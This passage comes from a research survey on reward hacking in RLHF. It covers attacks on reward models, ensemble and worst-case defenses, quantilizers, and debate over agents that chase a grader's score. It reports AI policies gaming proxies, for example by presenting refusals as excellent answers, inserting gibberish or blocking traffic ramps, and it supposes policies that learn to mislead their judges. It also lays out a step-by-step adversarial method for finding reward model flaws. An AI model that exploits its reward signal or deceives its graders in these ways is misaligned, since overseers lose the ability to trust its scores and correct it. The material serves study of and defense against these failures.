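| Misspelled and swapped words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

The plausible word swaps, the only one of these attacks missing from the training, still succeeded almost every time, although they needed about 70% more steps. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. The training reduced the model's average accuracy on two benchmarks of human preferences only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

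Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against ordinary and hardened reward models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the policies trained against hardened models won 52% to 54% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. They also stayed closer to the starting model. The improvement is statistically significant but small. The comparison covers finished policies, so it doesn't show whether hardening moved the point where quality starts to fall.

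Gemini is a better judge than the reward model because it was not used in training, so the policies could not learn its weaknesses directly. But language models share many weaknesses, and the policy that learned to present refusals as excellent answers had also fooled a judge it never trained against.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a much stronger attack, in which a second policy learns to write the bad answers. Their method has four steps:

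1. Take the reward model to be attacked, r₁, and a second reward model, r₂. Train a policy to maximize r₁ − λ·r₂, where λ is greater than 1, so that it looks for answers with a high score from the first model and a very low score from the second. If r₁ falls below its average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the policy gets a low reward instead.
2. Keep the answers that r₁ rates above average and on which the two models disagree far more than usual.
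3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that r₁ rates fairly highly, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

The attack worked on three of the best reward models of the time. Human judges, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, confirmed that the reward model had ranked the pair of answers wrongly in 100% of cases for a 27B Skywork model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Training an ordinary policy for too long produced such errors only about a fifth of the time.

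After two rounds of hardening, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the hardened models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. But in simulated experiments with a gold reward model, their best quality was only slightly higher. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

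The lack of a successful attack after two rounds isn't conclusive, because the defended Go programs also beat the attacks they knew and then lost to new ones. With more than about 1,000 examples, the final policies got worse. The researchers suspect this is because the examples were too similar.

The automatic labels in the third step are another weak point, because they count an answer as bad if the two reward models strongly disagree about it. Nearly all the answers that the attack found were bad, but a good, highly original answer might also cause disagreement, and a reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize it.

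Bukharin and colleagues had people confirm that the attacks worked, but used models to judge the policies trained on the hardened reward models. The judges were two language models and Llama-Nemotron 70B, which their own attack had fooled and which was also the gold model in their simulated experiments. One of the language models, Llama 405B, identified only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as errors, while people identified 83%. Using several judges is better than relying on one, but these judges clearly miss some of the errors that hardening is meant to remove.

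### Ensembles and the errors they share

The attack finds an answer only if the second reward model gives it a low score, so it misses bad answers that both models overrate. An older and simpler remedy has the same limitation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. They tried the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

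average score − λ · variance of the scores

Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

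Averaging the models' scores ranks the answer that fools one model above the good answer, while the two more cautious rules rank the good answer higher. All three rules give the highest score to the answer that fools every model.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of small reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model. The improvement was about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a weak KL penalty prevented it with almost no loss in the final score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the score.

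These results, which looked close to a solution, relied on labels from the gold model. The results changed when researchers at Google used human preferences instead. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

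The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. This diversity made ensembles more effective in one best-of-n test on summaries. The output beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

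Even the most diverse ensembles didn't stop the gaming. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from a low level to about 50%. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so people had shown no preference for them. Models trained to write high-quality summaries made them twice as long, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out the numbers. The individual reward models also rewarded these patterns, so combining the models made no difference.

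Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each model's error is a shared part, b, plus an independent part with standard deviation s. The average of K models then has error b plus noise with standard deviation s/√K. Five models cut the noise by more than half but leave b unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for trained policies. As the ensemble grows, the result approaches the policy that is best for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

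Disagreement is also a poor measure of quality for ordinary answers. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulated experiments, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise for most answers while catching a few very bad ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues also checked their main judge, a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, against PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 revealed more gaming in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the same data as the proxy can evidently miss gaming, so a gold score alone can't rule it out.

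Ensembles also take a lot of compute, since several models must score every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes AdvPO, which takes less compute because it estimates the uncertainty from a single reward model.

### Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

Another approach keeps the proxy unchanged and assumes that its error is limited. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true objective is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. But a policy that controlled some of the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast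 and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, measured over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had.

The definition makes it possible to calculate how bad things could get. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward can then be split into a part that the proxy captures and a part, Z, that it misses:

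R = r·P + √(1 − r²)·Z

Let p be the new policy's average proxy score and z its average value of Z. Nobody can observe z, but it can't be arbitrarily bad if the new policy stays close to the reference. The measure of closeness is the *χ² divergence*, which is the new policy's average of

(how often the new policy does this) / (how often the reference policy does this) − 1

P and Z are uncorrelated under the reference policy, and it follows that p² + z² is at most χ². The worst possible z is therefore −√(χ² − p²), and the new policy's true reward is at least

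r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²)

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to maximize this quantity. They describe it as a *max-min* problem, in which the policy maximizes its reward while an imagined opponent picks the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier maximized a simpler, slightly looser version, p − √(1 − r²)·√χ².

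How far to trust the proxy depends on the assumed correlation, r. The penalty disappears when r is 1, and the proxy is almost useless when r is near 0. For a policy with p = 1 and χ² = 2, an r of 0.9 guarantees that the policy beats the reference by 0.46 standard deviations. If r is 0.7, the guarantee is about zero, and if r is 0.4, the policy could be 0.52 standard deviations worse than the reference.

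In the rare-flaw example, one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The correlation is about 0.9993, so the proxy looks nearly perfect. A policy that always gives the flawed answer has a proxy gain of 2.1 standard deviations and a χ² of 9,999. The penalty in the simpler formula is about 3.8, which exceeds the gain, so the method correctly treats this policy as a possible loss. The policy's KL divergence is only 9.2. For an answer that is 100 times rarer, KL divergence rises to 13.8, while √χ² rises from 100 to 1,000, so a χ² penalty is much harsher on rare answers.

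But the guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed correlation, r. Someone who assumed r was 0.9999 in this example would calculate a penalty of 1.4 and wrongly conclude that the flawed policy was certain to be an improvement. An error in the fourth decimal place is enough to cause this mistake, and no realistic set of human judgments could measure a correlation that precisely.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five environments. For policies that act over many steps, they compared both how often each policy reaches a situation and what it does there. This matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change but leads to very different blood sugar levels. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

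| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
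| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The first four rows are probably the best evidence in this area that a defense can work. Their true reward is a formula in the simulator, so no judge had to estimate it. Several of the proxies were also hand-written rules that left something out, which adversarial training of a neural network wouldn't have fixed. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer couldn't do.

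In the last row, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they had found that a policy could game it too, given enough optimization. The advantage over an ordinary KL penalty is also small in that row (16.94 against 16.81).

Liu, Sun and Zheng found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which uses a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the reference policy does. That network had received too little training, and some policies still reached situations that the reference policy never visits. The correlation places no limit on how low the true reward could be in those situations. Training the second network for longer reduced the problem.

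Their max-min policies had the highest worst-case reward and were competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is weak evidence, because the method maximizes that same reward, calculated with the same assumed r. A broader test is more convincing: the researchers sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and in the traffic and pandemic simulations their policies had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

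The researchers had no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.9 for blood sugar and 0.4 for the language model. They also tried limiting the possible true rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The weights in the worst case then show which features the policy neglects. However, the method lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature outside the known set.

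### Protecting the policy update

The last method also leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts how much the policy learns from each score. In many versions of RLHF, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a scoring error turns a negative advantage positive, training reinforces an answer that it should have discouraged.

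Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, h, by a list of weights and adds up the results. For an answer with advantage A, the smallest change to those weights that brings the advantage to zero has size

Δ = |A| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features)

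Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers each lie at a distance of 2 from the average. One has an advantage of 0.6, so Δ is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and training keeps two thirds of the advantage. The other has an advantage of 0.1, so Δ is 0.1/2 = 0.05 and the multiplier is −1. Training makes this second answer less likely, although its score was slightly above average. In each batch, ε is set to reverse the updates for a chosen share of answers.

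The method adds almost no computing time and needs neither a second reward model nor the original training data. Its largest success was with a small model that wrote summaries. A gold reward model scored that model's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary training and 47% for AdvPO. The method had the highest win rate in five of six settings. In the sixth, it did slightly worse than ordinary training and clearly worse than a competing method. The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data, and they shrank as the models grew. An ensemble did badly in several settings, though the researchers had used smaller reward models in it to keep the total size comparable.

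During ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, but with the new method it stayed around 60%. The final gold score was higher than the best that ordinary training reached at any point, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it.

The judges were again models: an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Ono and colleagues also used the gold win rate to choose settings for every method they compared. This is fair to the competing methods, but it gives all of them information about the judge that a developer wouldn't have about the true objective.

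The calculation detects when an advantage's sign is uncertain, but it misses mistakes the reward model makes with confidence. If a reward model strongly overrates lists, an answer written as a list can have a large advantage and a large Δ, and training will reinforce it almost in full. The method also doesn't replace the KL penalty. At the weakest penalty the researchers tried, the gold score collapsed whether or not they used the method.

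## Can training do without a robust proxy?

Hardening makes reward models more difficult to exploit, but nobody has yet built one that is safe to optimize without limit. Another option is to design training that tolerates exploitable errors in the proxy. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, calls this *fault-tolerant alignment*. It compares robustness research to fixing bugs in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting the damage a bug can do. It favors fault tolerance, mainly because far fewer researchers have worked on it.

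The three main ideas for getting by without a robust proxy are to keep correcting the proxy with fresh human judgments, to build agents that don't try to maximize a score, and to optimize less. Each lowers the standard the proxy has to meet, but developers still can't ignore its errors.

### Exploitable helpers

The essay divides AI systems into a main system, which acts in the world, and *helpers*, which train it or check it. A reward model is a helper. The danger depends on whether the main system is able to exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. The essay rates several methods this way:

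| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and other training on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Testing and inspection tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

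These ratings are subjective, but the incentive to fool a helper is high wherever the helper's score is the training signal. A policy that only imitates people has no such incentive, but it can't become much better than the people it copies.

*Imitative amplification* is meant to get past that limit. A model works on a hard question by asking copies of itself smaller questions, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. Each copy has a reason to avoid questions that would make another copy fail. But one bad answer can cause errors in all the answers that depend on it.

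Tools that only check a finished model can still be gamed, though they seem safer because the model never trains on their results. A company that has spent a lot of money on a model will probably not discard it after one failed check. It will adjust the training and try again, and enough attempts may produce a model that passes without being any better.

The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy), a 45% chance that they will do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so a system that people could trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still qualify.

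Even a badly flawed reward could be good enough by that standard. Suppose a self-driving car gets 1 point for arriving and loses 10 for crashing, but also gets 3 points for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone with the right stickers could keep the car circling instead of taking its passenger to the destination, but the car would still lose points for crashing.

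The 20% reflects slow progress on image classifiers. In 2022, one of the best defenses with a mathematical guarantee correctly classified 77.8% of a standard set of photographs under very small changes. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, it classified 54.6% correctly. An undefended network from 2012 correctly classified 62% of unaltered photographs.

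Cryptography offers some hope that defenders will eventually win. For decades codebreakers defeated one cipher after another, including a 1975 standard broken in 1999, but its 2001 replacement has held up so far. A similar breakthrough in robustness might still come too late, because developers need reliable helpers while training the first very powerful systems.

The essay therefore recommends isolating the main system from any helper that isn't needed to train it, and using several very different helpers, because similar ones tend to share weaknesses. The adversary that beat KataGo also won about 3% of its games against two other Go programs without training against them, and a human player needed only a few games to adapt its strategy to one of them. Isolation can't do much to protect a reward model, though, since the policy has to train on its scores.

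### Correcting the reward model as training goes on

The main objection to the essay is that RLHF already tolerates faults in the reward model. In *online* or *iterated* RLHF, developers train the policy for a while, show people its latest answers, retrain the reward model on their judgments, and repeat. If the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, the bad answers appear in the new batch, people mark them down, and the reward model learns to score them lower.

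The corrected reward model will have other flaws, but it only has to be roughly right about the answers the policy gives now and those it could learn to give before the next correction. In the earlier argument in three inequalities, the proxy's errors likewise mattered only for policies that training could reach, and a short round of training can reach fewer of them.

On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive but not more dangerous, because developers need more human judgments than they would with a robust one. Proponents add that larger models have tended to learn more from each judgment, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving this efficiency. They also expect most exploits of a reward model to be harmless, since a policy that writes nonsense the reward model overrates is useless and developers will notice early.

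Some have also pointed to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, but policies trained with DPO overoptimize too.

Early experiments support the case for fresh feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected all their human feedback at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them. In some games, the predicted reward rose while the real score stayed poor. But these games are an easy test for human feedback, because anyone watching can see what has gone wrong.

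Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much updates would help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The updates therefore add b·d·log k to the gold reward. For the invented proxy with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.8, when d is about 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise it to about 4.3, and each further doubling of the rounds would add another 1.2.

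The prediction can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that enough updates would produce unlimited reward. More usefully, it implies that updates counteract b, which Gao and colleagues link mostly to extremal errors, but don't change a, which they link to regressional errors. This makes sense because each new reward model learns about the unfamiliar answers that the policy has begun to give, but still contains some noise. If the prediction is right, fresh feedback mainly removes the errors that make answers worse, and the remaining errors only slow improvement.

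The results in Go are less encouraging, since new adversaries kept beating KataGo even after nine rounds of attack and defense. But they were a harder test than online RLHF, because each new adversary could train at length against a frozen opponent, whereas online RLHF replaces the reward model before the policy has had that long to search for flaws. The essay's evidence from language models is more relevant. Developers had often updated their reward models repeatedly, but these still gave high scores to gibberish, so the developers still needed a KL penalty.

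### What could make fresh feedback fail

Training without a robust proxy may take far more corrections. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that contain any combination of 20 stock phrases. If each correction teaches it to stop overrating one phrase wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough, but if each teaches it only about the exact combination that people saw, it could need 2²⁰, or more than a million. KataGo's training against the ring trick was close to the second case.

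If it takes that much work, a developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. A reward model is meant to generalize from a small number of judgments, and an exploit is a case where it has generalized badly.

The policy may also find flaws in the reward model faster than new labels can correct them. Suppose new judgments reach the reward model every 200 training steps, and after each update the policy takes 50 steps to find another flaw. Training then rewards bad answers for 150 of every 200 steps. If finding a flaw took 1,000 steps, the next update would usually arrive first. So the outcome depends on how fast labelers work relative to how fast the policy finds flaws, and a more capable policy may well find them faster.

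Present success without a robust proxy may not carry over to tasks that no person can do. Much of RLHF may consist of bringing out abilities that a model already acquired by imitating text, which doesn't take much reinforcement learning. Teaching a model to do such tasks could take far more. Fresh human judgments might then be too slow or expensive, and developers would have to rely on the reward model for longer stretches. Optimists reply that a model may need to be smarter than the people it imitates to predict them well, in which case bringing out existing abilities could still achieve a lot.

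Another disagreement is whether temporary exploitation does lasting damage. Some worry that rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, might strengthen a tendency that later corrections teach the model to hide. Skeptics see little reason to expect this and think the policy will unlearn one exploit and perhaps find another. For ordinary RLHF, those who worry have largely conceded that the worst likely result is a policy that keeps switching between exploits forever, which would be useless but probably not dangerous.

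The essay suggests a precaution that would reduce the risk either way. When people find an exploit, developers can return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the corrected reward model. The policy then doesn't keep what it learned from the exploit, and the reward model only has to stop rewarding each exploit once it has been found. The extra cost of retraining would be a fair measure of how much a more robust reward model is worth.

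The objection is convincing for tasks that people can judge quickly and well. It shows that ordinary training can make the proxy somewhat more robust, but it doesn't really refute the robustness framing. Online RLHF is a form of adversarial training in which the policy produces bad answers and people label them. Its goal is still much more modest than that of the 2021 agenda, because the reward model only has to resist the current policy for a short time.

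All of this assumes that people aren't fooled. If the policy learns to mislead its judges, more frequent judgments will reinforce the deception. Scalable oversight is supposed to help people judge work that is too complex for them, but the helpers it uses may be exploitable too. Training the helpers to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious might reduce this problem. That may be easier than training them to judge every input correctly, but reliably detecting adversarial examples is also an unsolved problem.

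### Agents that don't chase a score

Another argument is that proxy gaming stems from the goal designers give the agent. In many proposals, an actor suggests plans and a grader scores them. If the actor's only aim is a high score, it has a motive to look for plans that the grader overrates. A policy in training may find such errors by chance, but this actor would search for them deliberately.

Supporters of the argument illustrate it with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care either about working hard and behaving well or about how highly she would rate his plans. At first the two versions of the boy act alike, because plans that involve hard work get high ratings.

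They diverge as he gets smarter. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unknowingly overrates any plan that puts her son near the gym. The boy who wants high ratings starts spending time there. Eventually he works out that certain meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million, and he stops bothering with school. The boy who cares about hard work has no use for the scribbles, because they wouldn't help him learn anything.

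If this is right, making the grader smarter is the wrong response. There are so many possible plans that some plan will probably fool almost any grader, and an actor that wants the highest score will look for it. Choosing a simple goal doesn't help much either, because an agent that wants a high rating for planting flowers has the same motive to deceive the grader as one that wants a high rating for improving the world. Supporters of this argument compare the design to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside, because one part of the machine works against another.

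They also argue that values can be imperfect in a way graders can't. One student may care a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, but both will study. A person choosing between three projects may pass over the best one because of a bad mood, but won't go looking for the project most likely to fool them. The boy who values hard work can still make a terrible mistake, such as asking a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distractions. But he would want to avoid such mistakes, so he has a reason to check his plans for them.

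Critics mostly accept that the second boy is preferable and ask how the mother could raise him to be that way. Suppose she rewards him whenever he takes on something difficult. He may come to value difficulty itself, enrolling in ever harder courses and getting worse grades. Likewise, developers who want an AI system to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for holding a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. It could then learn to value photographs. The people who rewarded the simulated claw for seeming to grasp a ball made the same kind of mistake.

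An agent with slightly wrong values would pursue them just as effectively as the other agent pursues its ratings. The critics conclude that this design moves the problem to an earlier stage, where errors in the grader's scores become errors in the agent's values.

Supporters reply that their design still has one fewer requirement. An agent that seeks ratings is safe only if developers give it the intended goal and also build a grader that withstands every plan it will ever think of, even after it becomes much more capable. An agent that values the task needs the right goal, and can then use its own intelligence to avoid errors.

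The critics answer that the two requirements overlap. To instill the right values, developers have to judge the agent's behavior accurately throughout training, and anyone who can do that has already solved much of the grading problem. They add that a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, which would make tricks easier to catch. Good values would also need protecting. Many people would probably damage their own values if they could edit their brains, and an AI system that makes itself smarter faces a similar risk.

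Both sides have a point, because the two designs may need different levels of accuracy. A grader facing an agent determined to score highly fails if the agent can find even one badly overrated plan. A grader used only in training might still work despite occasional mistakes, as long as they are too scattered to teach the agent anything consistent. But reinforcement learning makes mistakenly rewarded behavior more common, so this advantage could disappear in a long training run.

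The argument therefore offers a goal but no method for reaching it. Developers who want an agent to value its task will probably still train it with some score, and two agents that behave identically in training may have learned different goals. Tools for reading a model's reasons would help with both designs, since they could reveal when a plan scores well only because it fools the grader.

Good values also don't protect against this problem in best-of-n sampling. Even if the model that writes the answers cares only about being helpful, the selection step still favors answers that the proxy overrates.

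### Quantilizers

Developers can also optimize less, without changing the proxy or the agent's goals. Early stopping and KL penalties do this informally. *Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), come with a guarantee. MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead choose at random among good strategies that a person might plausibly use.

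A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, γ, which might describe how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their combined probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction, q. It then samples one of those actions in proportion to its probability under γ. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10% of γ by proxy score.

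The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For the actions it keeps,

Q(a) = γ(a)/q

For all others, Q(a) is zero. So no action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Now let H(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number that isn't negative. Then

expected harm = sum of Q(a)·H(a) ≤ (1/q) · sum of γ(a)·H(a)

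The last sum is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is therefore at most 10 times as harmful, on average, as the distribution it started from, and one that picks from the top 1% is at most 100 times as harmful. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million tries, the top-1% quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so the bound holds even if the proxy gives the most harmful actions the highest scores. It also holds if nobody knows what H is. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

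Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher on the proxy. If any action might be the harmful one, a strategy can guarantee the limit only by making no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under this constraint by making the highest-scoring actions the full 1/q times as likely.

The rare-flaw example, in which one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top proxy score, shows the bound at work.

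| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.00 |

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. With n draws, no answer can become more than n times as likely as it is with one draw, so expected harm grows by at most a factor of n. FAR.AI's essay treats best-of-n as a form of quantilization for this reason, although the two methods select answers slightly differently.

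The limit on individual actions also prevents a failure that the KL penalty allows. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a policy could give one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% could give them at most once in 10 million answers, even though its KL divergence from the starting model is larger, at log(1/q), or about 4.6 nats.

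A quantilizer is also less likely to hand its work to a dangerous optimizer. A system designed to find any good enough result might build another system that maximizes the score, since that would be an effective way to get one. If people hardly ever build such systems, γ gives that action a tiny probability, and the quantilizer can raise it by a factor of at most 1/q.

### What the guarantee costs

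The same inequality limits how useful a quantilizer can be. If a person would solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% will solve it at most once in 10,000. Quantilizers work best when good actions are better than average but still fairly common. They can't reliably take actions that are very rare in the trusted distribution, which are often the ones people want from very capable AI.

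This makes it tempting to lower q. *Embedded Agency* points out that a smaller q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the table, going from 10% to 1% helps, but going from 1% to 0.01% is disastrous. The best setting is about 1.4%, and it would be about 0.14% if the flaw were 100 times rarer. A developer who doesn't know how common the flaws are can't calculate the best setting, and the proxy score keeps rising as q falls below it.

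MIRI's summary also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit multiplies with each choice, so if a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion (10¹⁰) times as likely as it was under γ. Applying the rule once to a whole plan avoids this, but then the system gets only one tenfold improvement. Taylor suggested a compromise, in which the quantilizer has to keep its impact low only within a restricted domain.

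The hardest part may be finding a distribution to trust. A language model trained to imitate people is the obvious candidate, and RLHF already starts from one, but people write plenty of falsehoods and bad advice. If one in 1,000 of the model's answers contains dangerous advice that the reward model happens to overrate, a quantilizer with q = 1% could give such advice in one answer out of ten. To choose q safely, a developer would need a good estimate of how often the starting model's answers are harmful, including kinds of harm nobody has thought to check for.

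## What can a robust proxy still get wrong?

Researchers measure a proxy's robustness by comparing its outputs with labels they assume are correct. If the labels are wrong, a proxy can match them on every input and still do harm when a policy optimizes it.

Leo Gao, lead author of the 2022 overoptimization experiments, describes three gaps in RLHF. A reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and it doesn't fit even that data perfectly. The data also may not reflect what people intended, since labelers can only pick what looks good to them given what they can see. Hardening can bring a reward model closer to its labels on both familiar and unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't correct labels that don't match people's intentions.

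The 2022 experiments left out this last gap, which Gao wrote in an online summary "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment" (the problem of giving an AI system the right objective). This is an informed guess, with no measurements to support it. When a commenter suggested simplifying reward models as a general cure for overoptimization, Gao replied that this probably helps a lot but fails if the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. For example, "give a high score to whatever a labeler would approve" is a simple rule that fits a labeler's choices very well.

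### A proxy that makes no mistakes

Suppose an assistant has 10 hours to prepare a report. It spends a hours writing and b hours checking facts, and the true value of the result is

ln a + ln b

Each extra hour spent on writing or checking facts improves the report less than the one before, and neglecting either task ruins it. The labelers can judge the writing but have no time to check the facts, so their labels reward only ln a, where a is the number of hours spent on writing. A reward model learns this rule perfectly. The assistant starts with two hours on each task.

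| Hours writing (a) | Hours checking (b) | Score (ln a) | True value (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Optimizing the score helps at first, because the assistant puts its unused hours into writing. After that, it can write for longer only by checking facts less. Increasing writing time from 8 hours to 9.99 raises the score by 0.22 but lowers the true value by about 5.1, leaving 36 seconds to check facts.

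The true value rises and then falls, as gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but this reward model reproduces its labels without error. Someone who attacked it would find no errors to correct, because every score in the table is the one the labelers would have given.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that optimizes a score based on only some of the attributes a person values. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score ends up at its minimum.

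That alone may not be a disaster. If a rule guaranteed at least one hour of checking, the assistant would stop at a true value of 2.20, still higher than where it started. If the true value were a + b, moving hours from checking to writing would not change it.

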